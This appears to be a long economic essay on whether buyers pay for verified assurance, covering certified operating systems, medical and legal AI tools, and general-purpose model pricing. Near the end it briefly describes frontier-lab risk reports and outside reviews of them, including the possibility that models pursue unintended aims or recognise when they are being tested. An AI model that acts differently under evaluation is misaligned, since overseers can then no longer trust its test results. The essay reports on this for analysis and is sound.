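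WHIS gives prices only on request. *Choosing an OS for Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2025) puts licences for certified operating systems in general at €20,000 to more than €100,000, compared with little or nothing for uncertified ones. Certification takes weeks with a certified system, instead of four to six months or more. Suppose three engineers who cost €10,000 a month each would need five months to produce the missing evidence for FreeRTOS. That work would cost €150,000, so a €50,000 licence would save the manufacturer €100,000 even if SAFERTOS failed as often as FreeRTOS. This saving belongs in K in the buyer's rule.

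Some of the fee also pays for support, which buyers can get without a certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers free support for certain versions of FreeRTOS for a fixed period, then sells extended maintenance.

Houtermans advises manufacturers to buy a certified system when it will run functions at level 2 of IEC 61508 or above. A manufacturer might use a free one if the system only handles displays or logs, or if it has an experienced safety team. This roughly fits the buyer's rule, in which the buyers with the most to lose pay for assurance. But WHIS sells the product and Houtermans's firm sells advice on certification, and neither gives the share of FreeRTOS users who eventually pay.

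An uncertified operating system can still compete for safety work. Houtermans accepts that a manufacturer can qualify its own system, provided it produces the evidence itself. Demand for assurance therefore comes from whoever must approve the finished device, and a certified operating system is a convenient way to meet it.

It is harder to tell whether WHIS earns a rent. Endole's *Wittenstein High Integrity Systems Limited* classes it as a small company, with fewer than 50 employees and a balance sheet under £7.5 million, but small companies can be very profitable. Houtermans lists several rivals at the same IEC 61508 level, including QNX, VxWorks and embOS-Safe, and this competition should hold prices down. A customer that has already chosen an unusual chip may have fewer options, because the chip has too few users for a second supplier to recover the cost of verifying a version for it.

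### QNX and Linux in cars

The car market is much larger, and its main certified supplier, BlackBerry, publishes accounts. BlackBerry sells the QNX operating system to carmakers. QNX's rivals include Linux, which is open-source. BlackBerry's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, says that more than 275 million vehicles contain QNX technology, 20 million more than a year earlier and 100 million more than in 2020. BlackBerry works with the ten largest carmakers.

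These are the company's own counts, and they don't measure market share because one car can contain several operating systems. The division's revenue is a better sign of what customers will pay. The revenue figures below come from *Revenue and Segment Disclosures*, a note to BlackBerry's accounts, and include an asset-tracking product and a cryptography business as well as the operating system.

| Year to the end of February | QNX revenue | Direct cost of sales | Gross margin |
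|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $215.4 million | $33.8 million | 84% |
| 2025 | $236.0 million | $38.8 million | 84% |
| 2026 | $268.0 million | $45.4 million | 83% |

Growth has since sped up. QNX revenue reached $80.3 million in the quarter to August 2026, up 27% on a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BlackBerry lifts annual revenue forecast on strength in automotive software business* (2026). In April, BlackBerry (2026) put its royalty backlog, the royalties it expects from designs it has already won, at $950 million. By October, it put the backlog above $1.2 billion.

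About 80% of QNX's revenue comes from vehicles, or roughly $214 million in the last full year. That is about $11 for each of the 20 million vehicles added that year. The average royalty is probably lower, because the revenue also includes development tools and engineering services. If Linux were free and a software recall cost a carmaker $500 a car (an invented figure), QNX would be worth $11 a car if it either lowered the chance of a recall by 2.2 percentage points or saved $11 of engineering and certification work per car.

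Carmakers demand certification largely by choice. ISO 26262 is widely used but not mandatory, according to the project behind the seL4 kernel. BlackBerry tells investors that it needs certificates to stay competitive, meet contractual requirements and help customers certify their own products. ISO 26262 therefore doesn't bar Linux from the market, but a supplier without safety evidence may not win contracts.

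### Linux gains some assurance

Linux suppliers have responded by seeking their own safety assurance. ISO 26262 grades risks from A to D according to how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. Level D covers failures that could plausibly kill someone in most driving conditions and that the driver can do little about.

Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Linux, set out in 2021 to produce a "continuously certified" Linux for vehicles. In May 2025, the certification company exida gave the system a level B certificate. Exida assessed it as a component, not for a particular car, so a carmaker has to follow the documented assumptions about how to use it. The certificate covers only specific hardware, starting with one Renesas chip. Nissan is using the system to develop its next vehicle platform.

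Elektrobit, a German automotive supplier, sells Linux with assured software around it. A conference preview from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, describes a design of this kind, in which a hypervisor, which keeps several systems apart on one computer, lets a separate supervisor program monitor the Linux kernel. The hypervisor, supervisor and applications must meet the safety standards, while the kernel stays as it is and can be updated on its own schedule.

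Flaherty reports in *Functional safety assessment for open source automotive Linux* that the testing company TÜV Nord gave Elektrobit's system a positive technical assessment at level B. TÜV SÜD later issued a full level B certificate for the hypervisor that hosts the safety monitor, according to aeemobility's *Elektrobit*. If a smaller assured product can catch its failures, a general-purpose product can enter a safety market with most of its code unproven. Part of the payment for assurance then goes to the maker of the smaller product.

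A third supplier, Codethink, aimed for the top level, D. *Codethink Announces World’s First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (exida, 2025) says that exida validated Codethink's safety argument for using its Linux in systems up to that level. Peter Ladkin, a professor who works on these safety standards, congratulated Codethink on its progress in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (2025), but he found the concepts confusing and couldn't tell what the assessment claimed the system was suitable for. If he has trouble interpreting the assessment, a purchasing manager is unlikely to know how much to pay for it.

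So Linux gained assurance, mostly at level B, while QNX kept its certificate at level D and went on growing. Some cars also use both products. BlackBerry sells a hypervisor that it says lets customers run other operating systems, such as Android, as guests. A carmaker can use certified software for the brakes and a general-purpose system for maps and music on the same computer, so a new Linux sale doesn't have to replace a QNX one.

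Truck makers have recently made different choices about operating systems. In September 2026, Coretura, a joint venture of Volvo Group and Daimler Truck, chose QNX in a deal that BlackBerry calls its largest to date and values at more than $100 million in future royalties. The same month, TRATON (2026) announced a collaboration with Red Hat to open its own vehicle operating system to technology partners.

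BlackBerry warns investors that some customers have advanced their own software and are exploring open-source systems "perceived to be free to use". The largest customers have the most reason to leave QNX because they pay royalties on every car. Suppose a carmaker would have to spend $10 million a year to maintain a Linux-based system and keep it certified. At $11 a car, QNX royalties would reach that amount at about 910,000 cars a year. A company that builds 300,000 cars a year would save $6.7 million by staying with QNX, while one that builds 5 million would save $45 million by leaving. Red Hat could attract smaller carmakers too, since it can spread the cost of certification over many of them.

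### Does QNX earn an assurance rent?

QNX's gross margin overstates its profit because it excludes research, development and sales, which are most of the cost of software. The gross margin was 87% in the quarter to August 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *BlackBerry (BB) Q2 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *BlackBerry Reports Record QNX Revenue as Automotive Software Grows* (2026) puts the division's adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items) at $29 million. That is 36% of revenue.

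QNX therefore seems to earn more than its running costs, including the cost of keeping its certificates. It is unclear how much of the profit comes from assurance. Carmakers may also pay for speed, good tools or engineers who know the product, and switching is expensive once they have designed a car around QNX. A comparison with an uncertified version of QNX would separate these effects, but BlackBerry has no reason to sell one to carmakers.

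Investors can't be sure the profit will last either. Morningstar's *BlackBerry Earnings* praises QNX's momentum but rates BlackBerry's economic moat (its lasting advantage over competitors) as "None". The rating covers the whole company, including its secure-messaging business, so it is only weak evidence about QNX.

### seL4 and the limits of proof

If buyers paid according to the strength of the evidence, the seL4 microkernel should have done better than QNX. Its proofs are free to use and go further than the highest level of the Common Criteria requires. That level requires formal proof only down to the design and allows an informal argument that the code matches it. The seL4 proofs also cover the code and the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs.

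The seL4 project says its kernel is in use in cars, aircraft, critical infrastructure and defence. It suits jobs like the two described earlier, the helicopter in DARPA's HACMS programme and the device for switching between secret networks. In both, an attacker who got through could do enormous damage, and a small kernel could keep the attacker away from the important parts. But when BlackBerry describes QNX's main competition, it names Linux and doesn't mention seL4. Carmakers still pay BlackBerry more than $200 million a year, although seL4 is free and has a stronger proof.

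One likely reason is that the standards give little credit for exceeding them. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at levels C and D, but a company can follow the recommendation by writing a formal specification and testing the software against it. A carmaker gets the same level D certificate with tests or with a complete proof, just as the American rules give a firewall maker no extra credit for proving its code.

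A proof also doesn't replace the rest of a certification. The Common Criteria has five other classes of assurance requirements, including testing, support over the product's life and the search for vulnerabilities. DO-178C, the aviation standard, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and the seL4 proofs supply evidence for only some of them. Aviation authorities may also want evidence about Isabelle, the program that checked the proofs. The seL4 project knows of nobody who has yet qualified Isabelle for a DO-178C certification, but it expects that Isabelle could meet the requirements.

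The buyer of a microkernel still has to assemble most of an operating system. BlackBerry sells the operating system with a hypervisor, development tools, other supporting software and engineers who help customers comply with safety standards. A carmaker that chose seL4 would have to find or build much of this and then produce safety evidence for it. In the buyer's rule, the missing parts add to the capability gap, D, and the missing certification work reduces K. For most carmakers, both probably matter more than the difference between a well-tested kernel and a formally verified one.

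Where certification authorities must approve a product, as they commonly do in aviation and defence, uncertified products can't compete, including those that contain seL4. In cars, seL4 and Linux fall under the same voluntary standard, so seL4 could compete without a certificate. The seL4 project can't charge for its proof in either case, because it gives the proof away. A company that builds a certified product around seL4 can charge for integration, testing and support, but competitors can start from the same proof, so any profit above the competitive level would have to come from the work the company adds.

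### How well the comparison fits AI

These products had advantages that most AI systems lack. WHIS could list the ways FreeRTOS might fail because it had a description of what each function should do. A supplier of the mammogram reader can specify an acceptable error rate, but has no comparable list of the ways a neural network might misread a scan.

Operating systems for devices also change slowly. Red Hat got its first certificate about four years after its announcement, and WHIS verifies each version for a single processor and compiler. A certificate that took four years would be of little use for an AI model that its supplier replaces every few months. The work on Linux suggests ways around this. Red Hat is trying to keep its product certified as it changes, and in October 2026 it announced another addition, saying it would work with Ferrous Systems to support a safety-qualified version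 of the programming language Rust (Red Hat, 2026). Elektrobit's monitor is closer to what an AI supplier could do, because it can stay the same while the system beneath it changes. But it works only if it can recognise a failure, and a program that has stopped responding is much easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong customs code.

Carmakers also commit to an operating system for years, so BlackBerry can report a backlog of future royalties. The importer could replace its customs software within weeks if a general-purpose model became more reliable. A narrow AI supplier with QNX's share of customers might therefore have much less time than QNX has to recover the cost of its evidence.

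Some self-driving companies are choosing safety-assessed operating systems to run their AI, but the assessment covers the operating system, not the AI. Vimal (2026) reports in *Momenta, XHeart pick QNX OS for autonomous driving platform* that the self-driving company Momenta and the chipmaker XHeart are building their platform on QNX. S&P Global reports that Mobileye is integrating Elektrobit's Linux into its own self-driving system. An operating system's certificate can help show that the driving program gets the processor when it needs it and that a fault in the music player won't interrupt it. A carmaker that pays for QNX gets no evidence about whether the driving program recognises a pedestrian at night.

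## Narrow and general AI sold to the same buyers

Doctors and lawyers already choose between AI built for their profession and general-purpose models. They resemble the importer more than a carmaker choosing an operating system does, but few of the specialised products they buy come with assurance in the sense used here.

### Authorised devices and the codes that pay for them

In the United States, a company that sells software for analysing medical scans generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, including a record 335 in 2025. About three-quarters were in radiology. The total counts new versions of a product separately. A quarter of the entries are machines with built-in AI, such as ultrasound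 scanners, so a hospital can acquire authorised AI without setting out to buy it.

Authorisation usually provides less assurance than it might seem to. For 96% of the entries, the company had to show that its product was substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Only 21 entries took the route for high-risk devices, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced many AI devices' chains of equivalence back to products without AI.

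Authorisation hasn't guaranteed much paid use either. By the end of 2022, the FDA had granted 637 of the authorisations on its list. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the claims of 16 million privately insured Americans for 11 AI services, including software that examines retinas, livers and lungs. They found 14,133 uses between 2018 and 2023, involving about one patient in 1,900. Annual use grew from 335 to 6,939, but three-quarters of all uses were of one service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

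American hospitals and doctors claim payment with standard billing codes. According to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, an emerging technology may get only a temporary code, which records its use but doesn't ensure payment. The heart-scan service now has a permanent code.

A billing code can affect a hospital's choice more than evidence does. Suppose an insurer paid $8 each time the hospital used the $5 mammogram reader, but nothing for the 40-cent general-purpose model. The hospital would make $3 a scan from the reader, so it might choose the reader even if both products missed the same number of cancers. The $8 belongs in K in the buyer's rule.

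The American claims study can't show whether payment followed clinical evidence. It identified AI by billing codes, so it couldn't detect software that hospitals bought from their own budgets. None of its 11 services reads mammograms, although AI for that task has strong evidence behind it. In a study of more than 460,000 mammograms from Germany's national screening programme, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI support than without it (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*). The American claims do show that neither authorisation nor a billing code was enough to bring widespread use.

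### Specialised assistants and ChatGPT

As of July 2025, the FDA had authorised no device that used a large language model, according to *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Yet the share of doctors using AI in their practices rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, the American Medical Association reports in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The most common uses were summarising medical research and documenting care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

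OpenEvidence, one of the most popular specialised assistants, answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and gives references. The company estimates that 40% of American doctors use it daily, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, reports that two-thirds of American doctors use it and that investors value the company at $15 billion.

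Qualified professionals get OpenEvidence free, according to *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*. In December 2026 the company announced that US hospitals could also connect it to their electronic records at no charge (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). For these buyers, the specialised product is cheaper than a paid subscription to a general one. Its popularity shows that doctors find it useful, but does not show that they would pay extra for it.

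OpenEvidence has passed an outside audit of its data handling, but the audit didn't cover the accuracy of its answers. Prof. Valmed, a German product that doctors subscribe to, has a more relevant credential. It was the first system based on a large language model to gain EU certification as a class IIb medical device, which permits doctors to use it directly in clinical decisions.

Freudenberg and colleagues compared both products with ChatGPT-5 Thinking in August and September 2025. They asked each system for treatment plans for 20 invented breast-cancer patients. Seven specialists from different German university hospitals scored the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them.

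| Average result | ChatGPT-5 Thinking | OpenEvidence | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Quality of treatment | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Length of answer | 927 words | 322 words | 419 words |
| Time to answer | 159 seconds | 9 seconds | 35 seconds |

The specialists ranked ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 cases. Its longer answers may have impressed them. The researchers had also removed all citations, which took away one possible advantage of the specialised tools. Even so, a hospital that chose Prof. Valmed for its certificate would have received plans that these specialists considered less safe.

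Two later comparisons contradict each other. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which three leading general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate Expert AI. AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 doctors graded those to 100 questions based on real queries.

OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that the general-purpose models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training and that the researchers had failed to disclose a plan to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. Weeks after Spichak's article, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that an OpenEvidence model had scored 100% on MedQA,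 one of the benchmarks the company had objected to.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 doctors compare answers to questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and also preferred it to Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it.

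The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team took its real queries from an organisation's internal version of ChatGPT, so each kind of product did better on questions from its own users. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model.

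Rodman's habit suggests using both products, an option the buyer's rule leaves out. If the importer bought the narrow system for customs codes and kept the general-purpose model for letters, it would pay 50 cents more a shipment and lose none of the letter-writing. The narrow system would then be worth buying at an exposure of $167, compared with $493 if the importer had to choose one. This works only when the buyer can separate the tasks. A general-purpose model's extra abilities hurt a narrow seller less if customers can buy them separately for 2 cents.

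### Legal research

Law firms pay for specialised AI products. NexLaw's *The Honest Guide to Legal AI in 2026* gives starting prices of $428 per user a month for Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and $300 for Lexis+ AI. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month. According to the guide, some firms spend $900,000 a year on CoCounsel and Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters legal database. However, NexLaw sells a competing product, and Vaquill, another competitor, notes that Westlaw and Lexis have no clear public list price.

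A firm can justify the price difference even if it doesn't believe CoCounsel makes fewer mistakes. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, saving 82 minutes of work a month would cover the extra $408.

The sellers promised reliability, and some described their products as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) found that the sellers had published no evidence for these claims, then tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, while general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% in a separate study. The two studies used different questions, and both tested models that are now old. They suggest that specialised tools were better than general-purpose models, but far from reliable enough to use unchecked.

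The prices don't obviously follow the error rates. NexLaw cites an error rate of 17% for the Lexis tool and 34% for Westlaw's, yet CoCounsel costs more than the Lexis tool. This is weak evidence, because the products have changed since the tests and their databases differ. But if firms were paying mainly for measured reliability, Lexis should be able to charge more.

A later test found hardly any difference in accuracy. Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 American legal research questions to three specialised products and ChatGPT in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialised products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80%, but the specialised products scored six points higher on citing relevant and valid sources. At least one of the four companies is a Vals AI customer.

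The sellers with the best-known databases weren't in the test. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters chose not to take part and that vLex withdrew before publication. vLex said the test didn't suit its kind of product. Vals AI lets any company withdraw before publication, so a company that does badly can keep its result private. If customers insisted on independent evidence, staying out would lose these companies sales, so they have evidently decided that they can sell without it. Thomson Reuters advertises CoCounsel's research as "Fiduciary-Grade", which is its own description.

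Lawyers also remain responsible for the software's errors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A lawyer who has to check every citation anyway gains more from sources that are quick to check than from a slightly lower error rate.

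That helps explain why the databases are valuable. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says Thomson Reuters lets Anthropic's Claude search Westlaw, while LexisNexis keeps its content inside its own product. A firm that uses Claude with Westlaw has a general-purpose model do the research and pays Thomson Reuters for the sources.

### How buyers respond to price and quality

Buyers of general-purpose models also pay very different prices. *State of AI* (2026), by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. It concludes that suppliers of leading models can charge more where the stakes are high. Both organisations have a commercial interest in AI sales.

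The figure compares different models, so it mixes the effects of price and quality. Suppose a 10% price cut alone would raise a model's use by 15%, but models that cost 10% less are also worse, and their lower quality then reduces use by 12.5%. The comparison would show a rise of only 0.6%, even though buyers care a great deal about price and also care about quality. Separating the two effects requires following the same model through a price change, or watching what customers do when a cheaper model catches up in quality.

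Something like the second has happened on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of its traffic in mid-2025, despite their much higher prices. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers all closed models, and the laboratories' own traffic was still growing. But a shift this large suggests that many customers had been paying for performance and moved once they could get enough of it for less.

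OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the market's most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. It expects companies that have validated a model within their own systems to switch more slowly. It also cites Fradkin's finding in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that developers commonly use several models at once, much as Rodman does.

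Individual subscribers say they are sensitive to price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of these, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, about a fifth would move to a competitor, slightly more would choose a cheaper plan, and one in seven would give up AI tools. If they all did what they said, OpenAI's revenue from the group would fall by about 46%, before counting what the downgraders still paid. The price rise was hypothetical, so they may have overstated their reactions.

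Surveys of professionals give little support to Aguirre's view that distrust is the main barrier to adoption. Doctors' use of AI more than doubled in three years despite their reservations. About 40% told the AMA that they were equally excited and concerned, with patient privacy and the relationship between doctor and patient as their top concerns. Of the regulatory steps that would build their trust, they ranked clear liability rules highest. In the buyer's rule, such rules affect s, the doctor's share of the loss, and don't change how often the software fails. (The AMA's journals have a content agreement with OpenEvidence.)

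### Whether buyers reward models that admit ignorance

Buyers can already get outside evidence about one kind of failure in general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

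A low rate doesn't necessarily make a model the better buy, because the rate doesn't count the questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 60% of a buyer's questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest. The shares of correct answers are invented. The first model gives wrong answers to 23.6% of all questions and the second to 2.4%. If each correct answer is worth $1.00, the second model is the better choice once a wrong answer costs more than about 94 cents. A pharmacist might therefore prefer the second model, while a novelist looking for ideas might prefer the first.

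There is no clear sign that models with the lower rates sell better. The models differ in price, speed and ability, so even a large difference in sales wouldn't show that guessing was the cause. Earlier experience suggests that a supplier can do well without steady improvement. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the rate of invented legal citations didn't fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Yet ChatGPT had the highest share of paying users of any assistant in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Its customers may value other things more or not have noticed the errors.

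If buyers started paying for lower guessing rates, a general-purpose supplier could earn the premium. The test is much less specific than the importer's test of 2,995 customs codes, but it is free for the buyer and covers models the buyer may already use.

### A simulated market of specialists

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that seems at first to favour specialists. AI agents bid to work on each step of a task, and the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Successful work earns rewards, and every agent pays rent. Agents that run out of money disappear, while rich ones produce modified copies of themselves.

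In one experiment, agents answered questions about company finances. Each specialist could use one of four tools, such as a search of company filings, and the researchers then added a generalist that could use all four. The number of generalists rose briefly after about 11 tasks but soon fell back to one, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists developed precise instructions for their part of the work, while the generalist's instructions became broad and diluted.

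This is weak evidence about whether buyers would choose a verified narrow product. All the agents ran on the same general-purpose model and differed only in their instructions, tools and bids, so the specialists were not narrow models, and the generalist had none of the extra ability that a leading general-purpose model might have. No agent had a certificate, and no customer compared prices or worried about paying for a failure.

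The rules also guaranteed each new agent at least one chance to work, by always setting its bid slightly above its competitors'. Real suppliers have no such guarantee, because a hospital doesn't have to try a new mammogram reader even once. The experiment is better evidence that dividing a task among specialised agents can work well, and a general-purpose supplier could do that within its own product.

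### What buyers were paying for

A buyer is paying for assurance only if they would have paid less without the outside evidence. The authorised medical devices are the clearest candidates, because hospitals and insurers pay for some of them and companies can't legally sell them without a review. But these payments don't show how much more a hospital would pay for stronger evidence than the FDA requires.

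OpenRouter's customers paid for performance, and many switched from the leading American models to cheaper ones when those improved. Law firms paid for databases, citations and saved time, sometimes buying from sellers that did not take part in an independent test. OpenEvidence is popular with doctors, who don't pay for it.

Prof. Valmed could provide a more direct test of whether buyers pay for verification. If hospitals keep paying for it even when their own specialists prefer ChatGPT's treatment plans, they are probably paying for the certificate. They might still value the certificate because it permits them to use the product, rather than because it makes them trust the answers.

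## Whether the advantage lasts

A hospital that pays for Prof. Valmed today may not do so in three years, because ChatGPT could gain a certificate of its own. The buyer's rule shows how much such changes matter. Rearranging it gives the highest price a buyer will pay for the narrow system:

p_n = p_g − D + s·L·(r_g − r_n) + K

For the importer, that price was $2.02 a shipment. Suppose the customs supplier handles 500,000 shipments a year, so it needs 90 cents a shipment to cover all its costs, including assurance. The table changes one term at a time and keeps each earlier change. (The changes are invented.)

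| What happens | Change in the rule | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier makes its first sale | None | $2.02 |
| The general-purpose model learns to fill in shipping forms | D rises from $1.00 to $1.50 | $1.52 |
| The model seems more reliable, but nobody has tested it | The importer's estimate of r_g falls from 0.4% to 0.35% | $1.02 |
| An outside test shows the model's true failure rate | The estimate falls to 0.2% | Below zero (−$0.48) |
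| The importer counts the $900 cost of switching, spread over 600 shipments | K rises from zero to $1.50 | $1.02 |

After the outside test, the importer would reject the narrow system even if it were free. The supplier then keeps its existing customers because of the cost of switching, but a new importer has nothing to switch from and would choose the general-purpose model.

The supplier does much better if importers can use both products, because the rule then no longer includes D. The highest price falls from $3.00 to $1.00 as the general-purpose model improves, but $1.00 still covers the supplier's costs, even without switching costs.

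### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons to expect the capability gap to keep growing. It compares tools, which work out what to do and leave a person to do it, with agents, which act by themselves. A program that suggests a driving route, for example, is a tool.

Part of the argument is that people slow a system down. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. People may also stop being useful as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, including misclicks.

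Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult outside resources. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern concludes that buyers will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

Suppose a general-purpose agent could file the importer's whole customs declaration and save $3.00 of a clerk's time. That would cancel the narrow system's original $3.00 reliability advantage, and the importer would pay at most 2 cents for the narrow system. But without the clerk, nobody would see a mistake before customs did. If each of the agent's wrong codes then cost $2,000 instead of $1,000, the importer would pay up to $4.02 for the narrow system and keep the clerk. Greater autonomy doesn't always hurt a narrow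 supplier, because agents can do more than narrow systems but can also expose the buyer to larger losses. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the commercial pressure to adopt them will remain.

The argument also doesn't show that general-purpose systems beat narrow ones. An automatic insulin pump is narrow but acts by itself, while a general chatbot that only answers questions is a tool. For a product like the pump, good evidence may let the buyer remove the person from the process. Even if the best possible agent would outperform every tool, a buyer still needs evidence about the agent on sale.

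The customs supplier would be hurt more if general-purpose models became more reliable than if they became more capable, but developers may not use every advance to improve reliability. In a short talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager describes competitors that each choose a balance between security and performance. If someone discovers how to make systems safer at every level of performance, the competitors may trade some of the added safety for more performance. Trager thinks they could avoid this if they could verify what the others were doing. If general-purpose suppliers behave this way, the gap in capability will grow faster and the gap in reliability will shrink more slowly, which would give narrow suppliers more time. Trager offers a theoretical argument and no data on how often this happens.

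### Outside checks on general-purpose models

Suppliers of general-purpose models are also producing more evidence about safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in those industries is difficult, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

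OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. The company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them when its staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. It requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

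These measures cost too little to change the importer's choice. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases computing by about 20%. If that increase applied to every customer's task and OpenAI passed on the whole cost, the price of a 2-cent task would rise to 2.4 cents.

Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders assess its claims. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues,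 2025) had rated a similar risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". A supplier can therefore collect more evidence and still reach a less reassuring conclusion, because its models are changing too.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly due to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

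The review provided limited assurance because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their own work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it removed nothing.

METR had much better access to private data for a second review, which covered the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time METR published the review in November, Anthropic's customers could already use newer models.

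None of this comes close to guaranteeing how well a model does one task. OpenAI's safety cases are the furthest from such a guarantee because they concern how the company trains models and are still partly an aspiration. METR's reviews provide an outside judgement of a finished argument, but that argument is about catastrophes. Neither measures a model's error rate on a specific task, such as assigning customs codes.

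A general-purpose supplier could pay for that measurement. Matching the customs supplier's evidence for a thousand kinds of task would cost about $250 million a year, but matching it for only the 20 tasks on which narrow suppliers earn the most would cost $5 million a year. High profits therefore make a narrow supplier more likely to face a tested general-purpose rival.

### Certified rivals and weaker certificates

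Profits also attract other narrow suppliers, whose competition can remove the rent.

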